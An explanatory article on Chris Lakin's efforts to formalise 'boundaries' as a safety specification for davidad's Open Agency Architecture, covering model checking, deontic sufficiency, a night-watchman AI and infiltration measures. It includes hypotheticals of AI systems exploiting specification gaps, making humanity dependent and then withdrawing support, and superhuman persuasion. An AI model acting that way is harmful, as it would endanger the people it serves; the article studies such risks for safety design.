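# Chris Lakin on boundaries as a safety specification for davidad's Open Agency Architecture

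## Boundaries, the Open Agency Architecture and Lakin's part

In AI safety research, a boundary is the approximate causal separation between a living system and its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin and senses, or a national border. Between 2023 and 2024, Chris Lakin, who first posted on the forum LessWrong as Chipmonk, collected, explained and promoted ideas for holding a powerful AI system to a formal rule against violating the boundaries of people and other moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count morally. The rule would be part of a safety specification, a mathematical statement of which effects on the world are acceptable. The specification would be used in the Open Agency Architecture (OAA), a plan for provably safe AI that David Dalrymple, known as davidad, published in December 2022 as *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*.

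Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had developed the concept of a boundary earlier that year, and davidad built it into the plan. Lakin came to the subject a few months later. He gathered the scattered material, restated it as explicit claims, and questioned davidad about them. He later made his own proposals and organised workshops.

### Critch's concept of a boundary

Critch introduced boundaries in four posts between July and December 2022. In the index to his *«Boundaries» Sequence*, he said the series would start from a gap in how game theory treats bargaining and lead to AI alignment and the risk of human extinction. Game theorists describe each player by a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the player likes it. Theories of bargaining also need a fallback point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. Critch pointed out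 that the fallback stays fixed only if something protects it from the other party, such as, for many people, a home they can walk away to.

Chipmonk (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, the LessWrong index page for the topic, quotes Critch's shortest definition: "the approximate causal separation of regions" in a physical space or an abstract one such as cyberspace. Critch's examples include the cell membrane, the skin, a fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a local computer network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border. The separation is approximate because every real boundary leaks. It is causal because the inside and outside affect each other through the boundary. Sunlight, for example, affects a person's thoughts through the skin and eyes, and those thoughts affect the world through speech and movement.

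Critch did not use "boundary" to mean "an arbitrary constraint or social norm". In everyday speech, people set a boundary by announcing how they expect others to behave, and they can set one anywhere. A membrane exists whether or not anybody announces it, so Lakin often wrote "membrane" instead of "boundary" to keep readers from assuming the everyday meaning.

A boundary can be crossed without being violated. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch imagines two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If each opens its membrane through its own decision-making process, the exchange is not a violation. In the same post, he formalizes boundaries using Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that screen off the inside of a system from the outside.

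Critch's larger aim was to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. Much alignment research starts from what people want and asks how a machine could learn it. But an observer can only infer wants from behaviour, whereas flows of information across a boundary can, at least in principle, be measured from outside. (A reader objected that preferences are also part of the world and can be in plain view, as in a program with public source code, but granted that human preferences usually are not.) Lakin later gave the example of a bacterium in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024). Respecting it probably means leaving its membrane intact, which doesn't require finding out what it prefers. Not having to learn preferences made the concept attractive to someone who needed a short, checkable rule about harm.

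### How the Open Agency Architecture works

Davidad needed such a rule because of how his plan divides the work. Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, contrasts a single AI agent, which forms its plans internally and acts on them, with an "open agency" in which some models propose plans, others criticise them and others carry out the chosen steps. Davidad's architecture divides the work similarly and adds formal proof. He wanted only a system that could help end the "acute risk period", the time during which AI might cause a global catastrophe, without creating a worse danger.

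The work starts with a world-model, a mathematical description of how the world behaves. AI services called modellers draft pieces of it from scientific data, and people review the drafts much as programmers review one another's code. A version-control system records who has approved what and where reviewers disagree. Some of the services search for sequences of events that the current model allows but a human would find very surprising, since these may point to errors. The finished model includes a range of different sets of probabilities, and a plan has to work under all of them.

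Stakeholders then use the formal language of the world-model to state what they want and what they want to avoid. AI services called elicitors help them. Some elicitors work adversarially, looking for outcomes that satisfy everything the stakeholders have written down so far but that the stakeholders would hate.

The next stage is planning. A reinforcement learning system uses trial and error inside the world-model to search for policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A verified simulator gives it pessimistic scenarios in which its current policy could go wrong, and a model checker tries to prove that the policy stays within the stated limits. Because the stakeholders want different things, a bargaining procedure picks a policy that nobody could improve for one stakeholder without making another worse off. The stakeholders receive reports on that policy and on where the world is heading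 without it, then decide, perhaps by weighted vote, whether to deploy it. Once deployed, the top-level policy works at a high level of abstraction and delegates detailed tasks to narrow policies with very short time horizons.

The second stage thus produces the safety specification, which is the standard for the third. One reader of davidad's post condensed part of the plan into the toy problem of proving that a policy puts two strawberries, identical cell for cell, on a plate "and has no other high-level effect", with fairly high probability under every model in the range. The clause about other effects is the safety specification, and it is much harder to write down than the task of producing the strawberries.

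Davidad argued that model checking could rule out bad behaviour by a capable system entirely, whatever the underlying cause, but only "relative to the formal specification". If the specification leaves out the air that people breathe, the planner might find a policy that does its job and ruins the air, and the checker would correctly certify it. This wouldn't take much bad luck, because a powerful search for policies tends to exploit any gap in the theorem, as one reader remarked. A specification can also fail by forbidding so much that no useful policy passes.

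Davidad didn't want to rely on people judging the plans directly, because informal human judgement is buggy and inconsistent, both between people and within one person. He wanted a formal property that would conservatively guarantee limits on the most important bad outcomes and some minimum of good ones, and he compared it to the bright lines that laws have drawn through history. A commenter objected that humans are also poor at evaluating formal statements, even ones only a few hundred lines long. Davidad replied that he was hopeful, partly because the right concepts might be natural ones, so that the formal version could be "shockingly compact".

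The plan depends on four hypotheses. The scientific sufficiency hypothesis is that developers can train a world-model that is accurate enough to end the acute risk period and that humans collectively understand in full. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that there is a set of human-understandable features of the world's future course such that keeping them all near zero is feasible and makes existential safety highly probable. The model-checking feasibility hypothesis is that checkers can prove strong enough bounds on a trained policy soon enough to matter, using AI heuristics that speed up the checking but cannot affect its correctness. The time-bounded optimization thesis is that designers can limit a system's planning horizon so that it performs well without locking the world into one course. Davidad was "pretty confident" of this last thesis.

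He also expected that if any of the four were false, the failure would show before deployment and the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. That is easiest to believe of the checker, because if the proofs are out of reach, nothing goes ahead. It is harder to believe of deontic sufficiency, because an incomplete list of prohibitions still yields valid proofs, and the warning would have to come from the adversarial elicitors or the stakeholders' review. The plan therefore depends heavily on finding prohibitions that leave few gaps.

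### Who joined the two ideas

In his post, davidad named boundaries as the way to find them. He wrote that he was optimistic about deontic sufficiency largely because Critch and Scott Garrabrant had recently made progress toward formalising "a natural abstraction of boundaries". Garrabrant had developed a related formalism for separating an agent from its environment.

Davidad had made this connection earlier. In August 2022, within weeks of Critch's first post, he tweeted about a "night-watchman" AI that would protect its citizens and do little else. The utility function he proposed for it counted any violation of their «boundaries» as a loss. In *Reframing inner alignment*, posted on 11 December, nine days before the OAA post, davidad (2022) also discussed how to check policies against formal requirements and mentioned boundaries as a tool for specifying a core safety property. In a comment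 the following January, he called defending "the boundaries of existing sentient beings" his current favourite alignment target.

Others noticed the link between boundaries and the OAA before Lakin wrote about it. On 12 April 2023, Allison Duettmann's *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches* described the OAA as a modest alternative to building an AI that pursues everything humanity would ultimately endorse, and used Critch's work to explain its reliance on boundaries. She also drew a parallel with computer security, where programmers isolate each software object so that other objects can send it requests but cannot tamper with its contents.

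### Lakin's posts

Lakin created the LessWrong index page in the same month. On 3 May 2023 he published *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, in which he tried to list every post he could find that meaningfully connected boundaries to AI safety. He featured davidad's plan most prominently and quoted davidad's earlier remarks with their dates, which show that the link was not Lakin's idea. The compilation also covers Critch, Garrabrant and Mark Miller's work on computer security. Drawing on computer security, Lakin suggested that an agent's boundary consists of things only the agent can observe, which resemble read permission on a file, and things only the agent can control, which resemble write permission.

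Ten days later, Lakin published *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), whose title borrows the business term "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that works. The post argues that the first very capable AI systems need only the part of human morality that ensures safety. It proposes boundaries as a candidate for that part because they seem to explain what is wrong with many actions whose badness is otherwise hard to explain, and because they seem possible to formalise. Davidad commented that Lakin had described "my current best hope for deontic sufficiency" well, and said he would welcome anything better. He was endorsing a longer version of the post, which Lakin cut heavily that September. Lakin, however, wrote that he disagreed with one use davidad envisioned for boundaries, tasking an AI system with minimising boundary violations among its citizens,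 and promised an alternative.

On 19 September 2023 Lakin published *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, which he presented as largely a distillation of Critch's formal post, with simpler diagrams and less notation. He added a direct definition of a boundary violation as influence that gets inside a person without passing through the boundary in the normal way. An early version also contained the programme's boldest claim, Lakin's "main hypothesis" that most, if not all, active harm from AI can be formally described as forceful violation of the causal separation between humans and their environment. He later removed the passage, calling it unnecessary and "definitely not the only way to use boundaries".

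Lakin made more guarded claims in two companion posts published on 3 January 2024. In the one on formalising safety, he proposed that an agent's safety might largely consist in preserving its membrane, and said this would capture "a good chunk" of safety but not all of it. The other, *Safety First* (Lakin, 2024), argues for treating disaster avoidance as a separate and easier problem than getting AI to deliver everything people want. It consists mostly of quotations from davidad. Lakin noted that davidad had not reviewed it, and davidad replied in the comments that, since most of the words were his own, he could "hardly fail to endorse it".

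By then Lakin was preparing the first of the workshops, and he wanted to know what davidad hoped to get from the concept. Their exchange appeared on 6 February 2024 as *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, under both names. Lakin suggested that the boundaries in question are chiefly those around humans, that locating and protecting them would achieve much of what safety means, that this might be possible, and that a specification would still need other items, such as clean water and clean air. Davidad agreed with all of these claims, but with the first only "to first order", because he thought boundaries might also be useful for building the world-model. He credited the mathematical details to Critch. Lakin was not sure that was right and asked whether he meant the October 2022 post on Markov blankets, and davidad confirmed that he did.

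## Choosing what the safety specification should forbid

A proof in davidad's plan covers only what the specification mentions, so someone has to decide what goes into it. One option is to include everything people value. This target is usually called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Davidad considered CEV too hard to reach in time. In a passage Lakin quoted in *Safety First*, davidad proposed to "de-pessimize" instead, meaning to specify the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. That would give humanity time to work on CEV with less at stake.

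Another option is corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets its overseers correct it or switch it off. In the January 2023 comment where davidad named boundaries as his favourite target, he described corrigibility as "anti-natural or buck-passing" and human values as "ambitious or idiosyncratic". He thought boundaries had much less of either problem. In August 2023, in a post that *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes, he added that his proposal could work even if AI systems never valued humans as ends in themselves, as long as the systems' plans passed safety checks, including one for violations of people's boundaries.

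### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

Davidad's deontic sufficiency hypothesis is about features of finite trajectories, which are possible courses of events in the world-model up to some end point. Each feature gives a trajectory a number between minus infinity and zero. The hypothesis requires only reasonable confidence that keeping the features near zero makes existential safety highly probable, but it also requires that scientifically accessible technology can, with high probability, bring them all to zero. Because no feature can rise above zero, a plan cannot make up for a violation in one place by doing especially well in another.

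Davidad also indicated how strict the rule should be. He used Q for the property he was looking for, and *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, which is Lakin's May 2023 post under another title, reproduces his formula:

All Principles That Human CEV Would Endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ Don't Kill Everyone

The arrows mean "implies". In any future that satisfies Q, the AI system does not kill everyone. Any future that satisfies every principle humanity would endorse also satisfies Q, so Q never rules out a fully acceptable future. A ban on every cut through the skin could not be Q, because it would forbid surgery.

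*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which davidad proofread, uses his analogy to explain how a simple rule could be enough. People can protect their hearing without understanding music deeply, by keeping the sound pressure below 80 decibels. Written as a feature, the rule might give zero to any concert that stays below 80 decibels and subtract a point for each decibel above that, so a peak of 95 would score −15. A dull concert or silence would also score zero. The rule works because hearing damage depends largely on loudness, which is easy to measure. It is far from obvious that humanity's survival depends on a few such quantities, but boundary violations were davidad's main candidate.

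How long the list has to work also matters. Kolly and Segerie describe davidad as optimistic about finding conditions that ensure safety for a few weeks, until a better solution arrives. They warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. But davidad had suggested in the original post that the founding coalition might set the time limit for the top-level policy at "some number of decades". It is much harder to believe that a list could ensure safety for that long, because an unlisted harm would have far more time to build up.

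### Lakin's case for boundaries

Lakin's case for boundaries was that they explain why many acts are wrong and that they might be formalised. His examples in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* suggest how widely the concept might apply. Besides the bacterium, they include a nation, which keeps its sovereignty only if nobody invades, and a mind, which keeps its integrity only if it can resist manipulation.

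The philosopher William D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024) that moral behaviour and safe behaviour can differ. Deontology, the family of moral theories built on duties and prohibitions, looks safe because many versions of it contain strong rules against harm, but AI systems that follow standard versions "need not be especially safe". If boundaries explain why many acts are wrong, as the first of these arguments holds, that is better evidence that a rule about boundaries is a plausible moral rule than that it prevents catastrophes. D'Alessandro does support davidad's priorities, in that he would put safety before morality when the risk is grave enough, partly because people can usually reverse a safety measure but cannot reverse extinction.

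Lakin put his four claims to davidad in February 2024, in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* He added that the specification would cover not only humans but also, to some degree, animals and plants, and perhaps nations and institutions. He suggested Markov blankets as a way to locate the important boundaries, but said only that they would "somehow" be protected. He expected the needs that are not obviously inside anyone's boundary to form a "tractably small set".

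Davidad's one reservation was about modelling. A modeller can treat a liquid as a set of cells with a net flow across their borders, and davidad thought a general concept of boundaries might help a world-model connect different scales in this way. Building the concept into an AI system's basic vocabulary might also make the system more likely to represent moral patients as distinct entities. But his main plan was for people to help build the world-model, and boundaries could perhaps be a layer of interpretation on top of it.

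The two men agreed on almost everything except the details that the word "somehow" stood in for. They also left open which boundaries to include. One reader of the dialogue pointed out that some boundaries depend on a choice. Property rights and the sovereignty of a municipality vary with local law and custom, and people disagree about when a fetus or baby gets a boundary of its own. The reader thought it would be useful to allow for such choices, because developers could then match the system to boundaries that the law already protects.

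Lakin also asked whether davidad wanted anything from boundaries besides a formal account of safety. Davidad replied that he ultimately wanted to formalise injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, "at the most ambitious", excluding humans from cooperation. He took these three categories from the philosopher Garrett Cullity's *Concern, Respect, & Cooperation*. Lakin could see how boundaries would help with harm and autonomy. He later defined autonomy, in *What is autonomy?* (2024), as "not having your insides controlled by your outsides", and added that nobody can have it completely.

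He did not see how boundaries would help with cooperation, and asked for an example. Davidad suggested using them to identify the humans in a world and then defining a cooperative game in which those humans count as players. Without such a rule, an AI system that could model people's minds well enough might treat those people like computer-controlled characters in a video game. Davidad said he hadn't thought much about this direction. Lakin had similarly been thinking that other agents are sovereign from an observer's perspective only to the extent that the observer lacks information about their internal state. He wrote that "the boundaries abstraction falls apart" for someone who has a detailed brain scan of a person and can simulate it. That is a problem for the other two purposes as well, because the AI systems for which the rule matters most are probably the ones that would predict people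 best.

Davidad did not intend the rule to prevent every death. According to Kolly and Segerie, he said that the plan did not need "to load much ethics or aesthetics" to make existential safety highly probable. It could stop people dying of violence or pandemics, where the threat comes from outside, but probably not of cancer, which takes place inside the Markov blanket, so that intervening would conflict with preserving the boundary. In a post on formalising safety, Lakin writes, "If your physical boundary isn't violated, you don't die." This is too strong, since people die of cancer without such a violation. Those deaths don't contradict the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, however, because cancer doesn't threaten humanity's existence.

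### The night-watchman proposal

A rule about what one AI system may do to people doesn't stop anyone else from harming them. Davidad addressed this wider problem in August 2022 in tweets about a "night-watchman". The term comes from the night-watchman state, an idea popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which the government protects people from violence and theft and does little else. Davidad's watchman would be a single dominant AI system that takes on this role after the acute risk period ends. Its citizens might include AIs as well as humans. Everyone could then have their own AI system, because the watchman would prevent them from going to war. Davidad acknowledged that the arrangement would depend on the watchman never suffering a robustness failure. In February 2023 he added that it would need to threaten force credibly, although perhaps only to defend boundaries, "including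 those of aggressors".

The utility function he proposed is the minimum, over all citizens, of two quantities: the extent to which someone violates their boundaries and the extent to which they fall short of a baseline of natural resources. Both are zero at best and negative otherwise. He did not spell out how to combine the two for one person. The simplest reading is to take the lower number, as in this invented example:

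| Citizen | Boundary violations | Resource shortfall | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Ben | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Chloe | −2 | −3 | −3 |

The world scores −4, Ben's number. The watchman can raise the score to −3 by stopping the attack on Ben, but giving Ana everything she lacks wouldn't change it. If we added the two columns instead of taking the lower number, Chloe would be the worst off, at −5, and the watchman would have to help her first.

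Taking the minimum protects individuals from some trade-offs. The watchman cannot raise the score by pushing one person below −4 to benefit everyone else. But it would violate Ana's boundary, taking her from −1 to −3, if that rescued Ben completely, because the world's score would rise from −4 to −3. And as long as Ben remains at −4, Ana could also fall to −4 without changing the score.

A system that maximises this score is therefore different from one that must never violate a boundary. Davidad's OAA post contains elements of both. In a footnote, he specified that only the effects of the system's own actions on the features would count at first, while it builds planetary-scale infrastructure. This implies that the state of the world more generally would count later.

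### Strengthening people's own defences

Lakin didn't explain in May 2023 why he opposed giving an AI system the task of minimising violations, but his *Protecting agent boundaries* (January 2024) shows what he preferred. It begins with the example of somebody stabbing a cat with a sword. This can happen only if there is a sword, the sword and the cat collide, and the cat fails to resist or dodge. More generally, a violation requires a threat, a collision and a failed defence, so preventing any one of them prevents the violation.

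Societies already reduce threats by restricting access to nuclear and biological weapons, prevent collisions with traffic lights and witness protection, and improve defences by developing vaccines and encryption. When Lakin applied the scheme to AI, he skipped threats and collisions as "obvious/boring" and wrote only about defences. His suggestions included AI assistants that filter out manipulative information, help people with contracts and negotiate for them. He also suggested faster vaccines, personal antibody printers and, if nanotechnology makes them possible, physical shields.

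He explained this preference in a comment on his post about formalising safety. It can be very hard to know where another agent's boundaries are, and anyone who simply accepts other people's claims about them "can get mugged too easily". So in most everyday cases, someone who is distracted by others should become less distractible instead of blaming them. Lakin made an exception where self-defence is insufficient, such as when someone blows an airhorn in another person's ear. In such cases, society agrees to blame the person who blew it.

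A commenter on *Protecting agent boundaries* asked what "threat" and "dangerous collision" mean in full generality, and Lakin said he wasn't immediately sure how to define them. The commenter also worried that people would use their new defences to strike inside someone else's boundary, as they have with nearly all weapons. Lakin shared this worry but pointed out that encryption is an exception, because being able to keep a message secret does not let anyone read other people's messages. He could not find a physical equivalent, because vaccines made him think of bioweapons and nanotechnology had the same problem.

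Lakin still thought physical defence has the advantage when a large enough part of society coordinates, but the commenter was not convinced. The easiest physical defence to certify is a shell of very strong material, which holds only up to a certain impact energy. Beyond that, the commenter thought, only mutually assured destruction could last, and certifying it would require simulating the opponent. Lakin's approach therefore looks strongest for protecting information and weakest for protecting bodies, which violence and pandemics attack. If physical defence also depends on broad coordination, some of the night-watchman's job remains.

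The proposal came up again in July 2025, when Eric Neyman, an AI alignment researcher, published *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Neyman arrived at the idea independently and later learned that davidad and Drexler had considered something very similar in 2022. His watchman would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival superintelligences that might threaten the peace. It would leave one-off murders to national governments, whereas davidad's formula would count even a single murder as a violation.

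Some of Neyman's readers objected to the enforcer itself. One considered a global monopoly on violence alarmingly close to global authoritarianism and preferred to accelerate defensive technologies, much as Lakin had. Another doubted that anyone could rigorously define the initiation of violence, and asked whether trespassing or squatting would count. Lakin's comment on 18 July only directed readers to his dialogue with davidad, the wider work on boundaries and the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, and did not repeat or develop his disagreement.

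### Whether a finite list can be enough

The most direct challenge to the deontic sufficiency hypothesis came from a commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, who accepted that researchers could formalise boundaries but argued that no finite set of prohibitions would ensure existential safety. For example, an AI system could automate the whole economy, wait until humanity can no longer run civilisation without it, and then stop maintaining the machines. This would kill everyone who depended on the system without interfering with anyone's boundary.

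Lakin replied that this could be a violation after all. If Alice makes a promise to Bob, she gives him "a piece of herself", and he plans his future around it. If she then breaks the promise on terms that were not part of the agreement, she has stolen something from him. Likewise, an AI system that agreed to support humans and then stopped would be stealing from them. Lakin offered this argument tentatively, and it doesn't cover people who could come to depend on a system that never promised them anything. Also, once a boundary includes what someone was entitled to expect, an observer can no longer find it by measuring information flows, and being able to do so was a large part of the appeal of boundaries.

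Davidad's requirement that people have basic resources is a better answer, because mass starvation would drive that feature far below zero. But it works only if the deaths occur within the period the specification covers. The features apply to finite trajectories, so a plan could make people helpless before the end point and let them die after it. To rule this out, the specification would also have to limit dependence.

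The same commenter asked about killing Hitler in 1940, which most people would endorse even though it violates a boundary. Lakin wondered whether the theory might need a rule such as "minimize net boundary violations", which would allow one violation to prevent many. He disliked that this "gets really close to utilitarianism and that's gross imo", but conceded that he might see the commenter's point. His dislike of utilitarianism could also explain why he opposed an AI system that minimises violations, although he never said so.

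Adding an item for each counterexample may not solve the problem either. *a necessary membrane formalism feature*, research that Lakin helped fund, considers a person called Steve who shares an environment with a clever AI that wants to hurt him. Even if people close every loophole they can find, the AI may find others. The post concludes that Steve's membrane has to extend to the AI adopting any preferences that refer to him. This would make the rule partly about what the AI wants, whereas Lakin and Critch had hoped that boundaries would remove the need to reason about preferences.

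A commenter on *Safety First* argued that the minimal rule might be needlessly narrow. Large language models are trained on a vast amount of writing about human values, and even GPT-4, a model from 2023, could answer moral questions fairly well and point out the likely side effects of a plan. The commenter reasoned that if developers have enough control over a powerful AI system to stop it from killing everyone, they can also tell it not to do anything its language model classifies as a bad idea, at least without checking with people first.

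The commenter conceded that this probably wouldn't withstand a system searching hard for plans that the language model wrongly approves. A short rule is also easier for a mathematical framework to process. The commenter compared it to a zoo manual on how not to kill the orangutans, which might run to a few hundred pages, whereas a description of everything that makes people happy would take terabytes. Davidad's plan depends on such a framework because a model checker needs a formal statement to prove. But developers could still use both, with a short list of prohibitions for the proof and a language model to reject plans that pass it but are obviously bad.

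## Defining a boundary violation and testing the definition on cases

A model checker can enforce a rule against boundary violations only if someone has defined them precisely. Lakin's attempt, *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, builds the definition from a simple diagram.

### Infiltration

The diagram starts with a person, whose state at one moment influences their state at the next. The environment also influences its own future, and so does the boundary between the two, which for a person includes the skin and the senses. This gives three parallel chains through time. Lakin then adds arrows from the environment to the boundary and from the boundary to the inside, and arrows in the opposite direction.

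No arrow runs directly between the environment and the inside, so the boundary is a Markov blanket. Lakin defines a boundary violation as infiltration, which is direct influence from the environment on the inside. Direct influence in the other direction is exfiltration, as when someone reads a person's mind instead of listening to what they say. Lakin associates exfiltration with privacy but does not include it in the definition.

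Both arrows exist faintly in real people. Viruses in the air affect people in ways they cannot control, and brain waves leak out into the surroundings. Lakin answered that people actively work to reduce the leaks. But a rule against all infiltration would be impossible to satisfy, so the specification also needs a way to measure infiltration.

Critch had already supplied a measure in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He divides the world at each time t into the environment E, the inside V (for "viscera") and the boundary. He then splits the boundary into an active part A, which the inside mostly controls, and a passive part P, which the environment mostly controls. Speech would belong to A and eyesight to P. Infiltration is

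Infil(φ) := Aggₜ≥₀ Mutᵩ((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ))

Mut stands for conditional mutual information, which here measures how many bits the environment's current state adds to a prediction of the inside and the active boundary one step later, given the current state of the inside and the whole boundary. The symbol φ stands for a probability distribution over complete histories of the world. Agg combines the values from all time steps, for instance by taking their average or maximum. The choice matters because one brief attack would almost disappear in an average over a lifetime.

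Scott Garrabrant praised Critch's post but doubted that every feature of a boundary is either active or passive, since the inside and the environment might both control some features and neither might control others. Critch suggested assigning each feature to one category or the other using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among joint contributors. Garrabrant also disliked the treatment of time as a single sequence of steps. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad agreed that a global clock was "clearly inadequate". He preferred to record only which events causally precede which, and thought this might be enough for his purposes.

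### A worked example

An invented example shows how the measure behaves. A device that can act directly on a person's brain is set to 0 or 1, and the person's senses report 0 or 1, each determined by a separate fair coin toss. At the next moment, the inside copies the device with probability q and otherwise copies the senses. For simplicity, the example has only one time step and no active boundary.

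An observer who sees only what the senses report should guess that the inside will match it. The guess is wrong with probability q/2, because the inside copies the device with probability q and the device disagrees with the senses half the time. The observer's remaining uncertainty is h(q/2) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the binary entropy. An observer who also sees the device is uncertain only when the device and the senses disagree, which happens half the time, and the uncertainty is then h(q) bits. Infiltration is the difference between the two observers' uncertainties, h(q/2) − ½h(q):

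| Probability q that the device takes over | Infiltration in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | about 0.05 |
| 0.5 | about 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 |

A device that takes over one time in ten adds only about a twentieth of a bit. A specification that tolerates some infiltration, to allow for viruses and other leaks, might therefore permit a rare but complete loss of control. The measure also misses control when the operator always leaves the device set to 1. The setting then carries no information, so infiltration is zero even when q is 1 and the device controls the brain completely. To detect this kind of control, φ has to include histories in which the device is set to 0.

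Infiltration also measures information flow, not damage. If a coin toss decides whether someone gets an injection, knowing the result adds at most one bit to a prediction of whether the injection changed their body, whether it contains harmless saline or deadly poison. At a workshop in February 2024, Lakin realised that he had been conflating two kinds of harm, violating a boundary and dissolving it. He decided that the saline injection only violates a boundary, whereas the poison dissolves it by destroying the person's capacity to control it. Similarly, a thief who takes something from a house violates a boundary, and an arsonist who burns the house down dissolves it. Lakin thought that preventing dissolution mattered more for safety. A reader pointed out that enough violations can add up to dissolution, for example if a thief steals so often that the owner can't accumulate any property.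 Critch's formula doesn't distinguish between violation and dissolution, so a specification that used it would need a separate measure of damage.

### Davidad's definition of piercing

A needle and sunlight both cross the skin, but sunlight is harmless in normal amounts, so a definition of violation has to explain which crossings are normal. In January 2024, a reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* asked Lakin what "piercing" a membrane meant and listed seven cases to test the answer. Davidad replied with a definition.

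He first clarified that boundaries divide up an abstract causal model, which is a simplified version of a detailed physical world-model, rather than physical space. An action pierces a boundary if it causes the abstract model to make larger prediction errors than it otherwise would have. The model is compared with the best model that uses the same variables but allows any causal arrows across the boundary. If a model with those extra arrows predicts a person much better than the original model does, and an AI system's action created the difference, then the action pierced the boundary.

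This is closely related to infiltration. If error is measured as remaining uncertainty in bits, the best model of the worked example without an arrow from the device to the inside has error h(q/2), and the best model with one has error ½h(q). The difference equals the infiltration. Davidad's version adds a comparison with what would have happened without the action. It also uses an abstraction of how people typically behave, which could detect the device that is always on 1. A model of typical people would predict that the inside follows the senses, and it would be wrong half the time.

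### Seven cases

The first case was speech that distracts someone without touching them, which davidad thought was probably not a piercing. He saw no fundamental difference between sound and physical contact, but ordinary speech is part of the usual flow of information through the senses. A sound would pierce the boundary if it caused damage, meaning internal changes that a model of mental states would describe badly. A sound would also pierce it if it fell outside the boundary's normal "operating conditions", as with certain superstimuli, which are far more intense or compelling than anything people usually encounter.

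Sealing a house in concrete while someone is inside probably pierces the boundary, even though nothing touches the person. Typical people can walk to nearby streets, so a model of typical people would predict that this person can too, and the concrete makes that prediction wrong. Davidad added that if the person is already effectively imprisoned, more concrete adds no prediction error. This result is uncomfortable because an AI system could presumably make an existing prison harder to escape without violating anyone's boundary.

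Destroying all of someone's food sources is almost surely not a piercing, even though it could kill them. Davidad gave this as the reason the prohibitions need a few constructive goals alongside them, such as providing food. Giving someone free food that they would have bought anyway is probably not a piercing either, as long as they have their usual control over whether to accept it.

Withholding a cure from a dying person is definitely not a piercing, because failing to help has no counterfactual impact. A commenter asked davidad whether this holds even if the disease is about to violate the person's boundary and the cure would prevent it. Under his definition, withholding the cure still seems not to be a piercing, since the disease would have done the same damage if the AI system had not existed. His night-watchman proposal might imply the opposite, because it counts violations whoever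 commits them.

The last two cases were about influence. Offering someone a bad trade that they will accept because of an advertisement they have just seen is definitely not a piercing, because the person making the offer did not corrupt the tendency it exploits, but showing them the advertisement might be one. The advertisement counts as normal if its effect resembles typical human interactions, though davidad thought existing advertising was "already pretty bad". He called this a weak point of the concept and said the specification would need additional criteria against psychological harm, including superhuman persuasion.

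One of his suggestions was to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all. Isolated AI supervisors of roughly human ability would inspect each proposed action and reject it if they could interpret it as a meaningful message. A commenter thought the ban probably wasn't feasible, because countries were already using these systems as weapons in economic warfare and advertisers had a direct incentive to violate boundaries. Davidad also mentioned the writer Mariven's criterion for deception, but it requires modelling human mental states as beliefs about the world, which davidad thought was certainly not completely accurate. He wanted to see more proposals.

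The problem of persuasion extends beyond advertising, because persuasion enters through the eyes and ears in the normal way. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* argued that knowing an attacker can reach someone only through the expected channels doesn't help much. Someone trying to understand a hostile environment might even work out a harmful idea for themselves, without receiving anything recognisable as an attack. The commenter thought that in an environment run by a superintelligence, the only responsible choice might be to take in no information for a very long time, because people don't understand their own minds well enough to rule out such weaknesses. Lakin agreed that only the defender can reliably be responsible for preventing these attacks, and hoped his later proposal would address the problem.

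Lakin also replied to the reader's seven cases in the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, but he was less interested in verdicts than davidad was. He no longer wanted to treat piercing as necessarily objective, since it "certainly isn't always visible from every perspective". He preferred to ask which actions, by which agents, would best prevent an outcome if people did consider it a piercing. He thought the answers for the destroyed food and the sealed house depended on how far out the membrane extends and how much of the law it includes. The reader objected that property rights wouldn't settle the food case, because the food sources belong to a farmer and not to the person who starves.

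This was a retreat from Lakin's position in September 2023, when he described the separation between humans and their environment as roughly objective, or at least something different observers could agree on. He later added a note to his reply pointing readers to davidad's comment. Davidad's approach is more useful for a model checker because it gives a definite answer once the developers have fixed the abstract model and a tolerable level of error. But people still have to choose the abstraction, so some of the subjectivity Lakin noticed remains.

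### Consent and boundary protocols

Surgery shows why a rule against piercing boundaries needs exceptions. A patient may agree to let a surgeon cut through their skin to remove a tumour. Davidad pointed out in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* that an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the operation, and that the patient and surgeon could do nothing about it. He hoped that Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" would solve this. Lakin, who knew the idea second-hand, understood it to mean that an agent would find and follow the right protocol for dealing with another agent's boundary, and that cooperation would then be safe. Davidad thought a working version would be strictly better than his own approach, but he did not see how to work out the mathematics.

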